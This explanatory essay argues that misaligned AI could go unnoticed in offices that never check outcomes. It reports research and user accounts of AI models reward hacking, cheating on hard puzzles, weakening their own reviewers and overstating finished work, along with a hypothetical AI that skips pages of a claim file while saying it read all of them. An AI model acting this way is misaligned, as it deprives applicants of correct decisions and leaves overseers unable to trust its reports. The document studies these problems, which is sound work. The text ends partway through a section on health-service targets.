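# How misaligned AI could go unnoticed where outcomes are not measured

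## Why some offices never learn whether their decisions were right

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues something other than what its operators or users intend. How soon anyone notices depends a good deal on where the system is used. Faulty computer code will often fail a test, but when a system drafts refusal letters for a benefits office, the office may send the letter and close the case without later checking whether the applicant was entitled to the money. Schools have a similar problem with grades, and health insurers with the treatments they refuse to pay for.

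The claim that a misaligned AI system could go unnoticed for a long time in an office that never learns whether its decisions were right is largely an inference from two kinds of evidence. Researchers have studied how AI models behave, mostly in controlled tests. Auditors, courts and scholars of public administration have studied how offices fail, and most of the failures they documented came from simple rules, older predictive software or badly chosen incentives.

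### Outputs, outcomes and what a manager can see

An office's outputs are the things it produces and can count, such as letters sent, cases closed or essays graded. Its outcomes are the effects of that work on people, for example on their income, skills or health. An office that cannot observe outcomes usually tracks a proxy measure instead, such as the share of claims it decides within thirty days. Even a sensible proxy measure falls short of ground truth, which is the correct answer for a case, established independently of the system being judged.

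The American political scientist James Q. Wilson, in his 1989 book *Bureaucracy*, classified government agencies by whether managers can observe their employees' work and whether they can observe its effects. *Social sector productivity* (Tavich, 2017) applied this typology to the tasks of New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development. The pension and employment examples below come from that paper, and the insurance and teaching examples extend the same reasoning.

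| Type | Can managers observe the work? | Can they observe its effects? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production | Yes | Yes | Paying pensions |
| Procedural | Yes | No | Deciding whether an insurer will pay for a treatment |
| Craft | No | Yes | Helping benefit claimants into work |
| Coping | No | No | Teaching a class |

In the insurance example, prior authorization, an insurer decides before treatment whether it will pay. A manager can read every decision letter and time every reviewer, but does not see what happens to the patient's health afterward. In the employment example, the manager cannot easily prescribe or follow what an adviser does with each client, but can see whether the client stops receiving benefits. A head teacher does not see most of a teacher's work, and what the pupils learn also depends on their homes and their earlier teachers.

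Wilson was thinking of the day-to-day activity of individual employees. As Tavich points out, a manager can always count something coarser, such as the hours a social worker works or the number of children she sees. An agency that can observe neither its work nor its effects may therefore still have many figures to report.

Wilson himself advised caution with the scheme, which fits tasks better than whole agencies. Tavich found that even pension payment, the clearest production task in the ministry, includes fraud prevention, which requires much more discretion. An agency's work can also change type. In a review of *Bureaucracy*, the blogger davekasten recounts Wilson's story of the US Social Security Administration, whose staff took pride in getting pension cheques out on time and then had to start judging who was disabled enough to qualify for support. Deadlines slipped and morale collapsed.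 The review also recounts Wilson's example of workplace safety inspectors, who focused on minor rule violations that were easy to write up and gave less attention to health hazards that mattered more but were harder to measure.

### How feedback goes missing

Some results come too late to be useful. *The Problem of Defining Agency Success* (Wilson, 1993) described a good inner-city high school that sends few pupils to Princeton but many into jobs with large employers. The hiring may happen a year or two after graduation, when the school is busy with other pupils. The wait is longer for a child who is learning to read. Late results are a particular problem for an office that uses AI, because its supplier may have replaced the model by the time they arrive, so they describe a system no longer in use.

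Often nobody records the result. Wilson's school may never learn how many graduates found those jobs, because no routine reporting system tracks them. A benefits office that refuses a claim has no further dealings with the applicant, so it doesn't learn whether she finds work or falls behind on the rent. When people give up before applying, there isn't even a decision to review. Sidhu and Merluzzi (2026), in *Governments Are Counting AI Tools. They Should Be Measuring Public Value*, cite a federal estimate that eligible Americans forgo more than $140 billion in benefits each year, partly because the paperwork is too hard.

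An office's own decisions may also determine whose results it sees, a problem statisticians call selective labels. An insurer that pays for an operation receives the bills for whatever follows and can tell roughly how the patient fared. It may hear nothing more about a patient whose operation it refused to cover.

Even a prompt and complete record may not show whether a particular decision caused a result. Wilson noted that a hospital's recovery rate may reflect its patients' habits more than anything the hospital does. When a claimant finds a job, the adviser, the employer, the local economy and the claimant have all contributed. Resh and Cho (2019), in *Revisiting James Q. Wilson's Bureaucracy*, based their measurements on this problem. They coded more than 20,000 objectives that US federal agencies had set themselves between 2000 and 2012, according to whether the agency's own programmes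 could account for success or whether it depended on other actors and on social and economic conditions. The distinction had some predictive value, as politicization went with worse performance in production and craft agencies, which Wilson had expected.

Finally, people may disagree about what the right decision would have been. For *Fault Lines*, Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 policymakers, practitioners and voluntary-sector staff in the UK between June and August 2025, some of them about AI in services for children with special educational needs. Interviewees said one benefit of AI drafting is that it keeps support plans at a baseline quality even when staff are tired. One also reported that parents' biggest fear is that all the plans will start to look the same. An auditor who read every plan would still have to decide whether similar plans counted as a success. In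 *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, Relins and Birks (2026) argue that general-purpose AI makes this difficulty more common. The output of an older system that matched two photographs could be checked against a right answer. A model that writes an analysis or an assessment can get each fact right and still mislead by omitting evidence or giving it the wrong weight, and there is no agreed standard for judging when that has happened.

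An office can close some of these gaps with money and effort, for example by telephoning a sample of refused claimants a year later. Wilson proposed something similar for the police. He thought they relied on figures, such as arrest rates and response times, that might bear no relation to public order. He wanted them to survey residents and count street problems in small areas before and after an intervention, but he expected only a minority of police chiefs to want to do this. Surveys cannot, however, settle a disagreement about what a good support plan is.

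Routine software work has few of these problems. A programmer writes code along with tests that state what it must do, runs them after every change, and knows within minutes which ones failed. A failure usually points to a particular fault that nobody disputes. However, Relins and Birks cite a 2025 experiment by the researcher David Rein in which AI-written code passed its automated tests but was still often unfit for use. A programmer who suspects this can open the code and try it, while a benefits office that doubts a decision would have to find the claimant to check it.

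### One refused claim, explained three ways

Suppose a woman applies for a disability benefit and submits a 60-page file. A specialist's letter on page 41 establishes that she qualifies. An AI system drafts a refusal on the ground that the medical evidence does not support her claim, and a clerk sends it.

The refusal may be an honest error. The system may have read the whole file, as the office intended, but misread a crucial line on page 41 because the scan was poor.

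The refusal may instead come from a system that correctly followed a bad instruction. In that case, the office wanted to clear a backlog and had told the system to refuse any claim that lacked the standard medical form. The specialist had written a letter instead of filling in the form, so the system refused the claim, as a human clerk under the same instruction would have done.

In the misaligned case, the office had asked for a decision on all the evidence, and the system was capable of making one. It processed only the first twenty pages, enough to write a letter that would pass as considered, and stated in the letter that it had reviewed the full file. Its behaviour aimed at a letter that looked finished rather than the correct decision the office wanted. The system could behave this way without being conscious or bearing the applicant any ill will.

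All three failures produce the same letter and appear in the office's statistics as the same closed case. To tell them apart, someone would have to check the scan, the written instruction, and a log of the pages the system opened. A single case may not be enough, since one skipped page can be an accident. It would be stronger evidence if the system skipped pages mainly where no reviewer was likely to look. Better scanning would fix the misreading and a new instruction would fix the bad target, but neither would stop a system from skipping pages and reporting that it had read them.

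The line between a bad target and misalignment can be unclear, because developers also set targets when they train a model, and the model may learn to satisfy the training measure at the expense of the task. The distinction depends on what the people operating or using the system intended. If the office meant the rule about the form, the system followed it faithfully, but if the office would be dismayed to learn that the system skips pages, the behaviour is misaligned, whatever in its training produced it. These questions don't come up until somebody finds out that the refusal was wrong.

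### What AI does in these offices, and what agencies record about it

The US government publishes the fullest public list of such systems, an annual inventory that the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) collects from federal agencies other than the Pentagon and the intelligence services. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) puts the total at 3,611 uses across 56 agencies, up from 1,757 a year earlier.

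That overstates the growth. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) puts the increase at 69 per cent, and its figures imply about 2,130 uses in 2024, so the lower number was probably an incomplete count. Brookings also counts 41 reporting agencies, while GovExec counts 56. Changes in reporting account for part of the remaining increase. NASA went from 18 listed uses to 425, but its spokeswoman said in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* that the agency's actual use had not changed much. Some entries also don't describe working systems. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) counts 1,818 that agencies had deployed or piloted.

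Many of the entries have nothing to do with decisions about people, but some clearly do. Brookings found that 17 uses at the Social Security Administration, about half of that agency's list, support service delivery and benefits processing, and that 89 at the Department of Health and Human Services support health and medical services. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, is piloting AI in prior authorization.

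Agencies labelled 445 uses "high-impact", which obliges them to follow minimum rules on risk. The label applies only where AI is the principal basis for a decision or action, and agencies decide for themselves whether it is. They concluded that 110 of the uses they listed were not high-impact, although OMB presumes that they are. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the previous administration's AI policy, told FedScoop that the boundary of "principal basis" can be very hard to identify, because AI so often informs a human who then decides. For example, a system that drafts refusals for a clerk to sign could be classified either way.

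OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) sets out what agencies must report about results. Agencies describe the problem a system should solve, the benefits they expect, the system's outputs, and the data they used to train or evaluate it. For high-impact systems in full operation, they also state whether they tested the system beforehand, whether they have a process for monitoring harm, and whether people can appeal. They do not have to report what the tests found, how often the system is wrong, how many people appealed and won, or whether the expected benefits arrived. An agency may hold such figures elsewhere, or volunteer them in a free-text answer, but it can complete the form without having measured any outcomes. Brookings found that even the required information on managing risk is incomplete for more than 85 per cent of deployed high-impact uses.

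Sidhu and Merluzzi complain more broadly that governments count their AI tools and neglect what the tools do for the public. They warn that a system can have excellent fraud figures while it wrongly cuts off eligible people. Even the essay's example of better practice shows how hard the habit is to break, because Wisconsin counted an output but only estimated the outcome. The state used AI to speed up occupational licensing and issued 35 per cent more licences over two years than in any earlier two-year period. It estimated that workers gained $54 million in wages by starting sooner.

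Testing a system before use could make up for some of what an office will not learn afterwards, if the tests resembled the work. *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) examines 1,304 papers on benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks that developers use to score AI agents. Its criteria were realistic tasks that form part of a larger process and belong to public-sector work, and scores that include cost and fairness as well as accuracy. No benchmark met all the criteria, and relevance to the public sector was among the largest gaps. An office that buys an agent because of its benchmark scores therefore knows rather little about how the agent will handle, for example, a disability file.

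British councils do not seem to fill the gap with their own measurements. Lyu and colleagues' interviewees said that councils usually express savings from AI as hours saved, which seldom allow them to reduce a budget. One called return on investment "really hard to prove", but felt that a public authority had to prove it. The interviewees also said that councils rarely discussed error rates, rework or backlogs when they discussed AI, and gave little thought to complaints or appeals when they measured its effects. The 17 interviewees, recruited partly through the researchers' own contacts, do not represent every council, and the study did not check their accounts against council records. But the pattern they describe is consistent with the federal form, which also has a place for the expected gain but none for mistakes.

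The same interviewee described a near miss. A social worker had used Microsoft's Copilot to summarise an assessment, and the summary "called out something completely different" from what the assessment contained. She caught the error because she read the summary before anyone acted on it. The interviewee thought that if she hadn't, the client might not have received the right care plan. Skipping the check would also have added a few minutes to the time the council could count as saved.

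## How AI models learn to look successful on work that is hard to check

Developers check an AI model's work while they train it, but there is so much of it that most checks have to be quick or automatic. Whatever the checks miss can shape what the model learns to do.

### How a grader's blind spot becomes a habit

Developers first train a language model to predict text, then train it further by reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a task, a grader scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Over many rounds, the model acquires whatever tendencies led to high scores. It can keep those tendencies when a customer uses it, even if nobody grades its work there.

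A program can grade a mathematics problem by comparing the answer with a known solution. Letters and medical advice have no single right wording, so developers often use a rubric, a list of criteria for the task, and have a second AI model judge whether the answer meets each one. If a rubric for the disability refusal awards points for citing medical evidence, explaining the rule and telling the applicant how to appeal, a model could earn every point without opening page 41.

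*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) expresses the problem as a sum:

judge's score = true quality + bias + noise

The bias term covers features that can raise the score without improving the answer, such as length, flattery, and claims that the answer is correct. Unlike noise, which tends to cancel out over many answers, bias shifts scores in the same direction each time, so training can raise the score by increasing the bias without improving quality. This is reward hacking, which means scoring well on the measure used in training or testing without doing the intended task.

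The danger is greatest on hard-to-check tasks, where nobody can quickly determine the quality of the work, even with expert knowledge or a program. A grader may then give good work the same score as work that only looks good, which often takes less effort to produce.

Models can also learn to mislead human graders. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained models on human-style feedback and gave people three to ten minutes to judge each answer. People approved the trained models' answers more often, but those answers were no more likely to be correct. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points on reading comprehension and 18 on programming. Those models are now obsolete, and much of the later research has studied automatic graders.

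### Training against a faulty grader

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) describes an experiment in which a small language model had to replace every digit in a sequence according to given rules, but the grading program checked only the last two digits. Each prompt also contained a hint that was right in those two places and wrong before them, so the model could pass by copying it. After 20 rounds of training, the program accepted 99.4 per cent of the model's answers to test prompts, and only 2.2 per cent were correct.

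A model's reward can rise while the share of its answers that are correct falls. Let *p* be the share of answers that the grader accepts, and *q* the share of those accepted answers that are wrong. If the grader never rejects a correct answer, the share of all answers that are correct is *p*(1 − *q*), but the model's reward depends only on *p*. If *p* rises from 60 to 90 per cent while *q* rises from 30 to 60 per cent, the reward goes up by half, but the share of correct answers falls from 42 to 36 per cent. The share of correct answers is falling whenever *p* × (the rate at which *q* is rising) exceeds (1 − *q*) × (the rate at which *p* is rising).

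In simpler simulations, Moya and colleagues found that the effect of training on correctness depended on how many of the accepted answers were wrong at the start. When a tenth were wrong, reward and correctness rose together. When three-tenths were wrong, correctness rose and then fell, and when half were wrong, it fell throughout. When more of the accepted answers are wrong, wrong answers have more influence on the next round of training, which can make them more common still.

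The researchers also proved that a developer cannot detect the problem from the training records alone. If the grader gives the same verdicts when every accepted answer is right as when some are wrong, training leaves the same records in both cases. Only outside information about which answers are correct can distinguish them. When the researchers had an auditor check a random quarter of the accepted answers and used the results to correct the training, the model got 95.2 per cent right. However, this auditor always knew the right answer, which a person reviewing disability claims would not.

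*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) compared the effects of training models with a lax grader and a strict one. The researchers gave models descriptions of trains, some travelling east and some west, and asked for a rule that explained the direction, such as "trains with a red car go east". The lax grader accepted any answer that labelled the given trains correctly, even a list of which train went where. The strict grader renamed the trains first, so a real rule still worked but a list did not. The researchers trained two identical models on the same task, one with each grader. The model trained with the lax grader increasingly earned points for answers that the strict grader would have rejected, while the other model showed almost no gap between the two graders' scores. Since only the grader differed, it caused the difference in behaviour.

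In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) used one score that the model could see and a hidden score that measured the behaviour they wanted. In one of their small text-based games, a boat earns points for crossing arrows on a track, and the hidden score measures whether it completes laps. Models learned to step back and forth over a single arrow. At the two largest model sizes tested, the visible score settled at about 22 and the hidden score ended near zero, although completing laps would have earned about 50. There was no such gap before training. In a second game, where the model had learned to take a forbidden short cut, giving it a longer memory of past moves and prompts that encouraged exploration did not remove the gap.

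The prompts did not include an instruction to complete laps, so part of the result came from the models misunderstanding the goal. When the researchers stated the goal to a larger model that they had not trained, its hidden score rose from −9 to 22. A stronger reasoning model reached 48 without the instruction. Training worked well in a game where the visible score matched the goal.

### Closer to office work: medical and science answers

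Much office writing, unlike a puzzle, has no right answer. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, came closer to that kind of work by training models to answer open-ended medical and science questions, using either a cheap, weak AI grader or a stronger, more expensive one. A panel of three leading AI models then marked the same answers against the same rubrics.

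At regular intervals during training, the researchers measured what share of the criteria that the grader had just begun to credit were rejected by all three panel members. With the weak grader, this share rose from 39 to 65 per cent in medicine and from 63 to 75 per cent in science. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15 and 21 per cent in medicine and between 19 and 28 per cent in science. The better grader therefore helped a lot, but it still credited some answers with things they had not done.

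Graders made three kinds of mistakes, in roughly equal numbers. They gave full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, credited claims the answer never made, or accepted a passage just because it was on the right topic. For example, if a criterion asks a refusal letter to explain why a specialist's evidence is insufficient, a careless grader might credit a letter that only mentions the specialist.

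The strong grader also could not make up for an incomplete rubric. AI judges that used the rubric preferred the model's answers from after training, while AI judges that assessed the answers as a whole preferred its answers from before training. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. The judges' verdicts are not ground truth, but the panel agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agree with one another. On a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weak grader improved at first but later lost a quarter of its gain, even as its training score kept rising.

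### Harder tasks bring more shortcuts

Released models also take shortcuts in tests, more often when the task is difficult. On the train puzzles, Helff and colleagues counted 40 shortcuts across the ten easier levels and 458 across the ten harder ones. GPT-5-mini took more shortcuts when it had more computing time, with none at its lowest reasoning setting, 32 at the middle one and 84 at the highest. In some answers, models disguised the list of trains as a general rule, which would make those answers harder for a hurried reader to reject.

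Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, planted two kinds of shortcut in three puzzle games, a hidden file containing the solution and a bug in the game's code, so that a program could record every use of them. They ran five models at five levels of difficulty, ten times for each combination. For most models and games, cheating was more frequent at harder levels. Explicitly forbidding it reduced it but did not end it. In longer sessions of one word game, a model that had cheated once was almost certain to cheat again.

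A low cheating rate on puzzles is weak evidence of how a model will handle case files in an office. In the same research, across a larger set of 21 games and twelve models, average cheating rates ranged from 8.5 to 28.5 per cent, and a model's rate with one kind of shortcut did not predict its rate with another. Grok 4.1 Fast, for example, read the hidden solution in 56 per cent of its sessions but never tampered with an opponent's instructions.

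### What Greenblatt saw in use

In April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, published a detailed account of similar behaviour in real work, *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*. The essay draws mainly on his own use of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, two models from the AI company Anthropic. He found that the models often oversold their work, played down problems, and stopped early while claiming to have finished.

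In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to a different way of scheduling tasks. The model wrote new versions of most functions but left the program running on the old ones. The existing tests passed because the code they tested had not changed. The model's report presented the leftover functions as a deliberate choice for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked whether it had done the conversion, it answered that it had not. In another case, a script for setting up computers produced errors and failed, but the model reported that the job was done.

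The parts that models skipped tended to be difficult ones whose absence was not obvious right away. Their reports often listed many completed steps, sometimes with check marks, but mentioned omissions only vaguely or not at all. Greenblatt saw models cheat well over half the time on some kinds of very hard tasks, though he was unsure how widely that applied.

He tried to catch these problems by having a second AI model review the work, which usually gave a reasonable picture of simpler cases. But reviewers sometimes believed from a write-up that a model had achieved something it had not, occasionally even after he had told them to look for that exact kind of cheating. When models set up their own reviewers, they sometimes gave instructions that made the reviews more lenient. Favourable reviews could also be a poor guide to progress, because attempts in which the model cheated looked better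 but accomplished less. He estimates that prompts and reviews tailored to the problem resolved about 80 per cent of one aspect and 50 per cent of another.

Greenblatt calls the underlying tendency apparent-success-seeking, meaning that a model makes work look well done at the expense of doing it well. He suspects the main cause is poor grading of hard-to-check tasks during training. This explanation fits the experiments, but he does not test it in his essay.

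He attributes the behaviour to a jumble of habits that did well in training, not to coherent sabotage, and says he has not seen Anthropic's models lie in an obviously intentional way. One of his examples comes close, however. He did not let a model stop until it had written that it had completed a full checklist, and the model sometimes wrote this when it was plainly false.

Some AI company employees who replied to the essay accepted much of the description but thought it left out the good news that current models generally admit their shortcuts when asked and do not seem to pursue hidden long-term plans. In an office, these admissions help only if someone thinks to ask, and a clerk who receives a plausible refusal letter has little reason to question it.

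The evidence is limited because it comes largely from one experienced user, who often gave the models unusually hard tasks and let them run for long periods without supervision. He expects fewer problems in ordinary programming, where a person works closely with the model. He also acknowledges that he cannot always tell misalignment from a lack of ability.

Greenblatt's forecasts also concern demanding work of this kind. He gave about a 70 per cent chance that the behaviour would be greatly reduced within a year, or at least no longer be one of the main obstacles to using the models, and about a 45 per cent chance that it would almost disappear. But he thought it very likely to persist on tasks that are very hard to check, where experts often disagree and checking the work is not much easier than doing it.

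### What developers have reported since

The year he allowed runs until April 2027, and developers' system cards, which describe the tests a company ran on a model before releasing it, already point to some improvement. According to the technology vendor Digital Applied (2026), Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 put the rate of dishonest summaries of coding work at 4.6 per cent, compared with 65.2 per cent for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6. But honest summaries on a coding test evidently did not guarantee careful work elsewhere. Another summary of the card, *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), describes recurring failures from 886 internal sessions, including Mythos 5 skipping checks that would have taken almost no effort and presenting guesses as facts.

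Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the successor models, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, reports fewer false claims of completed work than in previous models. It also describes the new model as less honest under pressure, because it is more likely than recent Claude models to lie when an operator instructs it to, provided it judges the harm to be low. In a benefits office, such a lie would be a case of the model following a bad instruction rather than of misalignment.

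Good test results may also overstate how well a model behaves in use. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, November 2026) examines the system card for Mythos 5.2. In 43 per cent of the records from an automated audit, Anthropic's tools found signs that the model was treating the situation as a test and that this had affected something it did, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. As cheema points out, the card contains little evidence on whether this awareness made the behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

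OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a related caution that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". It also has a section on metagaming, OpenAI's term for a model reasoning about how it will be graded. A public agency can learn from these cards that a supplier has reduced some known problems, but the cards don't give an error rate for the agency's own letters.

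### From code and research to letters, grades and case notes

None of the studies described so far measured this behaviour in benefit letters, school grades or case notes. The closest evidence comes from medical and science answers, but these were responses to exam-like questions that involved no case file and no applicant waiting for a decision. So the claim that office systems will behave the same way is an inference, and it is stronger for some tasks than for others.

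There is some reason for optimism about ordinary cases. A 60-page disability file might come to 40,000 tokens, the word fragments that models process. Greenblatt usually saw Opus 4.6 begin to cut work short after roughly 500,000 to 700,000 tokens. A model that reads one file at a time should stay far below that, but one that works through a long queue in a single session might not. Many claims are also simple, and models take fewer shortcuts on easy tasks. Shortcuts are more likely when a file contains conflicting medical opinions, and those conflicts also make it harder for a clerk to spot a wrongly refused claim.

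Some tasks are also easier to check than others. A log can show whether the system opened the full file, and an expert with enough time could often establish whether the applicant qualified. Experts may disagree about the right grade for an essay or the right support plan for a child, even after careful study. Greenblatt was writing about difficult research when he predicted that the problem would persist, but by his criteria grading and planning are more prone to it than routine eligibility decisions.

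A supervisor can check a case note against a recording of the meeting, if there is one. Without a recording, the supervisor may have only the note itself. A model that has learned to produce text that looks complete could fill in every heading in the template and still leave out the most important thing said in the meeting.

Researchers could test this directly by giving models realistic files with known correct answers and varying the files' length and difficulty. They could then compare the claims in each letter a model writes with what the model read, and check whether errors cluster where reviewers seldom look.

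### Whether commercial pressure will fix it

AI companies have good reasons to solve this problem. Customers complain if a model marks a program as finished when it does not run, and the companies want to use their own models for research, where overstated results waste time and money. Greenblatt therefore expects fairly quick progress on the forms of the problem that are easier to notice and measure.

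Better training methods are also available. In *RubricArmor* (2026), AI models write poor answers designed to score well, then revise the rubric until those answers no longer do. Models trained on the repaired rubrics did best in 13 of 15 comparisons. However, an AI judge confirms each defect, so its mistakes can end up in the new rubric. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes a remedy that takes less work: leaving out a random part of each rubric at every training step, so that the model has no fixed target to exploit. Leaving out 30 to 50 per cent of the criteria worked best. The method made hacking harder but did not eliminate it.

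The best hope for public offices is that a fix developed for programmers also works for other tasks. If developers teach a model to report honestly on all its work, a benefits office would gain too. Greenblatt thinks methods that generalise in this way could mostly solve the problem, as long as the models are not deliberately working against their developers. But companies might instead improve the grading of commercially important tasks one at a time, and he doubts this would do much for work that is harder to measure.

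Benefits offices, schools and insurers are poorly placed to push developers for better models. A software company that finds a false claim of completed work can complain or switch suppliers, but a benefits office that never discovers its wrong refusals will do neither, and may even renew the contract because the letters read well and go out on time. Developers could in principle learn from results that arrive later, since a business plan that is hard to judge today may be easy to judge in six months. But a refused claim seldom produces a later result that shows whether the refusal was right.

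## How targets and compliance measures can hide bad work

A benefits office that never learns whether its refusals were right will usually judge its AI system by figures it already collects. Those figures may have been a fair guide to quality until managers began to rely on them. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, trace this idea to the economist Charles Goodhart, who was explaining why the British government's money supply targets had failed to control inflation in the 1980s. Goodhart's law holds that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone uses it for control, because people behave differently when they know how others will use the data. For example, prompt letters may be a sign of a well-run office when nobody sets a deadline, but once managers reward promptness, staff can also achieve it by reading less of each file.

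### When pay depends on only part of the job

In economics, a principal–agent problem arises when one party, the principal, relies on another, the agent, whose efforts it cannot fully observe. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies agents who have several tasks, only some of which the principal can measure. In one of its examples, a teacher is paid a bonus for test scores. Tests can measure basic skills, but they are poor at measuring curiosity or creative thinking. The bonus may make the teacher work harder, but it also gives her a reason to spend less effort on encouraging curiosity and creative thinking and more on teaching basic skills.

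In the model, the agent divides effort among tasks at some personal cost and receives a fixed wage plus a bonus for measured results. Whether the teacher should get a bonus for test scores depends on whether this quantity is positive:

B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

B₁ is the value of a little more effort on basic skills, and B₂ is the same for thinking skills. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂, which comes from the teacher's cost of effort, is how much effort she takes away from thinking skills for each unit she adds to basic skills. The bonus is worth paying only if the extra test preparation is worth more than the teaching it displaces. A more accurate test does not change this condition, because even a perfect test of basic skills measures only basic skills. If the two kinds of teaching help each other, the ratio is negative and the case for a bonus gets stronger.

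In Holmstrom and Milgrom's first proposition, a builder divides his time between finishing by the agreed date, which the homeowner can measure, and care and attention to detail, which she cannot. They assume that he can move time freely between the two, that a job done without any care is worthless, and that he will do some work for a flat wage. Any bonus for punctuality then leads him to spend no time on care, so the homeowner does best to pay a flat wage.

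The result depends on the builder being willing to do some good work without a bonus. For an AI system, the nearest equivalent is whatever care it acquired in training, and training against a weak grader can erode that care. A benefits office cannot restore that care by changing how it pays the supplier, because the developer has already trained the model.

Another of the paper's remedies may transfer better to AI. Holmstrom and Milgrom found that an employer should put the easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another, and give strong incentives only for the first. By the same reasoning, an office could set a speed target for the AI system that registers claims and none for the one that weighs medical evidence.

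### An AI with an incomplete objective

*Governing AI Agents* (2025) notes that economists can treat AI alignment as another principal–agent problem. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) models a version of this problem in which people value several features of the world but give an AI an objective that includes only some of them. People want more of every feature, but resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one means less of another. The AI keeps raising its score for as long as it can.

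They proved that if such an AI settles on a final state, every omitted feature ends up at its lowest possible level. If an omitted feature were still above its minimum, the AI could raise its score by reducing that feature a little and using the freed resources to increase something in its objective, so the state would not be final.

A second theorem gives conditions under which people's well-being can fall below any given level. One condition is that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable, which is typical when there are diminishing returns. The other is that at least one feature left out of the target can fall low enough. Under these conditions, the result holds for any optimization method and any incomplete choice of features. In the paper's example, an online content recommendation system optimizes advertising revenue and engagement quality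 but ignores content diversity and community well-being. Total value rises at first, then levels off and falls.

In an invented example, an office has ten units of effort to divide among speed, completeness of forms and correctness of advice. The value of its work is the sum of the square roots of the three amounts, so each unit added to one area helps less than the last. The office's measured score leaves out correctness.

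| Speed | Forms | Correct advice | Measured score | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.33 | 3.33 | 3.33 | 3.65 | 5.48 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4.00 | 5.41 |
| 4.5 | 4.5 | 1 | 4.24 | 5.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 4.47 | 4.47 |

From the first row to the last, the score rises by 22 per cent and the value falls by 18 per cent. A manager who sees only the score would report steady improvement. Most of the fall in value comes at the end, when removing the last unit of effort from correctness reduces value by over three times as much as removing the first 2.33 units. Mild pressure on an incomplete measure may therefore do little harm.

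The effect of the target also depends on where the office starts. An office that had put all ten units into correct advice would have a value of only 3.16, and even the lopsided target would improve it. The harm in this example is also milder than in the second theorem, because effort cannot fall below zero. Real advice can be worse than none if it persuades an eligible person to give up.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also identified ways to avoid these losses. If the AI leaves every unmeasured feature unchanged, a higher score is a real gain, but designers would struggle to enforce this across a large and partly unknown set of features. Alternatively, people can regularly revise the objective so that it always contains whatever matters most at the time. In the model, this works if the AI sacrifices unmeasured features only to gain measured ones and changes the world slowly compared with how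 fast people respond. People must also see the full state of the world before each revision. An office with no record of whether its advice was correct would not know when to put correctness back into the objective.

The theorems describe what happens when a system completely optimizes a fixed objective. They do not establish how far any particular AI system will go, and an office's system may stop well short.

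### What common measures would let through

In the earlier example, an AI system reads 20 pages of a 60-page disability file and drafts a refusal stating that it has read all 60. Its turnaround time would be excellent, since reading less is faster. A target for turnaround also favours refusing a claim over asking the applicant for a missing document, because a refusal closes the case sooner.

The refusal would count as one closed case in the completion figures, just as a correct decision would. If the applicant gave up and applied again a year later, the office might count two closed cases. When the system reports which steps it has finished, the completion rate can also include checks it skipped.

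Template compliance is slightly more demanding. A program can check that a letter names the relevant rule, refers to medical evidence and explains how to appeal. But it would still pass a letter that misstated what the specialist wrote, or gave the same stock reasons as hundreds of others. Such a checklist closely resembles the rubrics that developers use in training, so training may already have made a model good at satisfying it.

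User satisfaction scores depend on which users the office surveys. Caseworkers may like a confident draft that needs no editing. Applicants may rate an assistant highly because it tells them what they hope to hear, and discover only months later that they missed a deadline. People who gave up after being wrongly refused are unlikely to fill in the survey.

Counting human sign-offs does not show whether a person examined each case or how reliable the reviewers are. The record of a sign-off is usually a name and a time, and it would be the same whether the clerk opened the file or only read the letter.

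The refusal could therefore do well on all five measures, since none of them covers whether the decision gave the applicant what they were entitled to. A sixth measure of the same kind would not help. Bevan and Hood read Holmstrom and Milgrom's model as showing that when measures omit important parts of the work, neither a few good ones nor a larger set of poor ones will prevent serious distortion.

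### Waiting times in the English health service

Bevan and Hood examined what happened when the English health service came under strong pressure to do well on such measures. From 2001 the Department of Health published a star rating for each organisation, based on about 50 kinds of targets, a few of which counted most. Managers whose organisations did badly faced public embarrassment and a greater risk of dismissal.

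Reported performance improved fast. The share of patients who spent more than four hours in an emergency department fell from 23 per cent in 2002 to 5.3 per cent in the spring of 2004. By March 2003, almost nobody in England had been waiting more than a year for a planned hospital admission. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had no star ratings, and there 10, 16 and 22 per cent of waiting patients, respectively, had been waiting that long.

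Some of the improvement was real. National auditors found that patients were more satisfied when they spent less time in emergency departments. An LSE account of Bevan's research quotes the health-policy writer Nicholas Timmins, who had "no doubt" that the targets worked and that waiting times fell "sharply and steadily".

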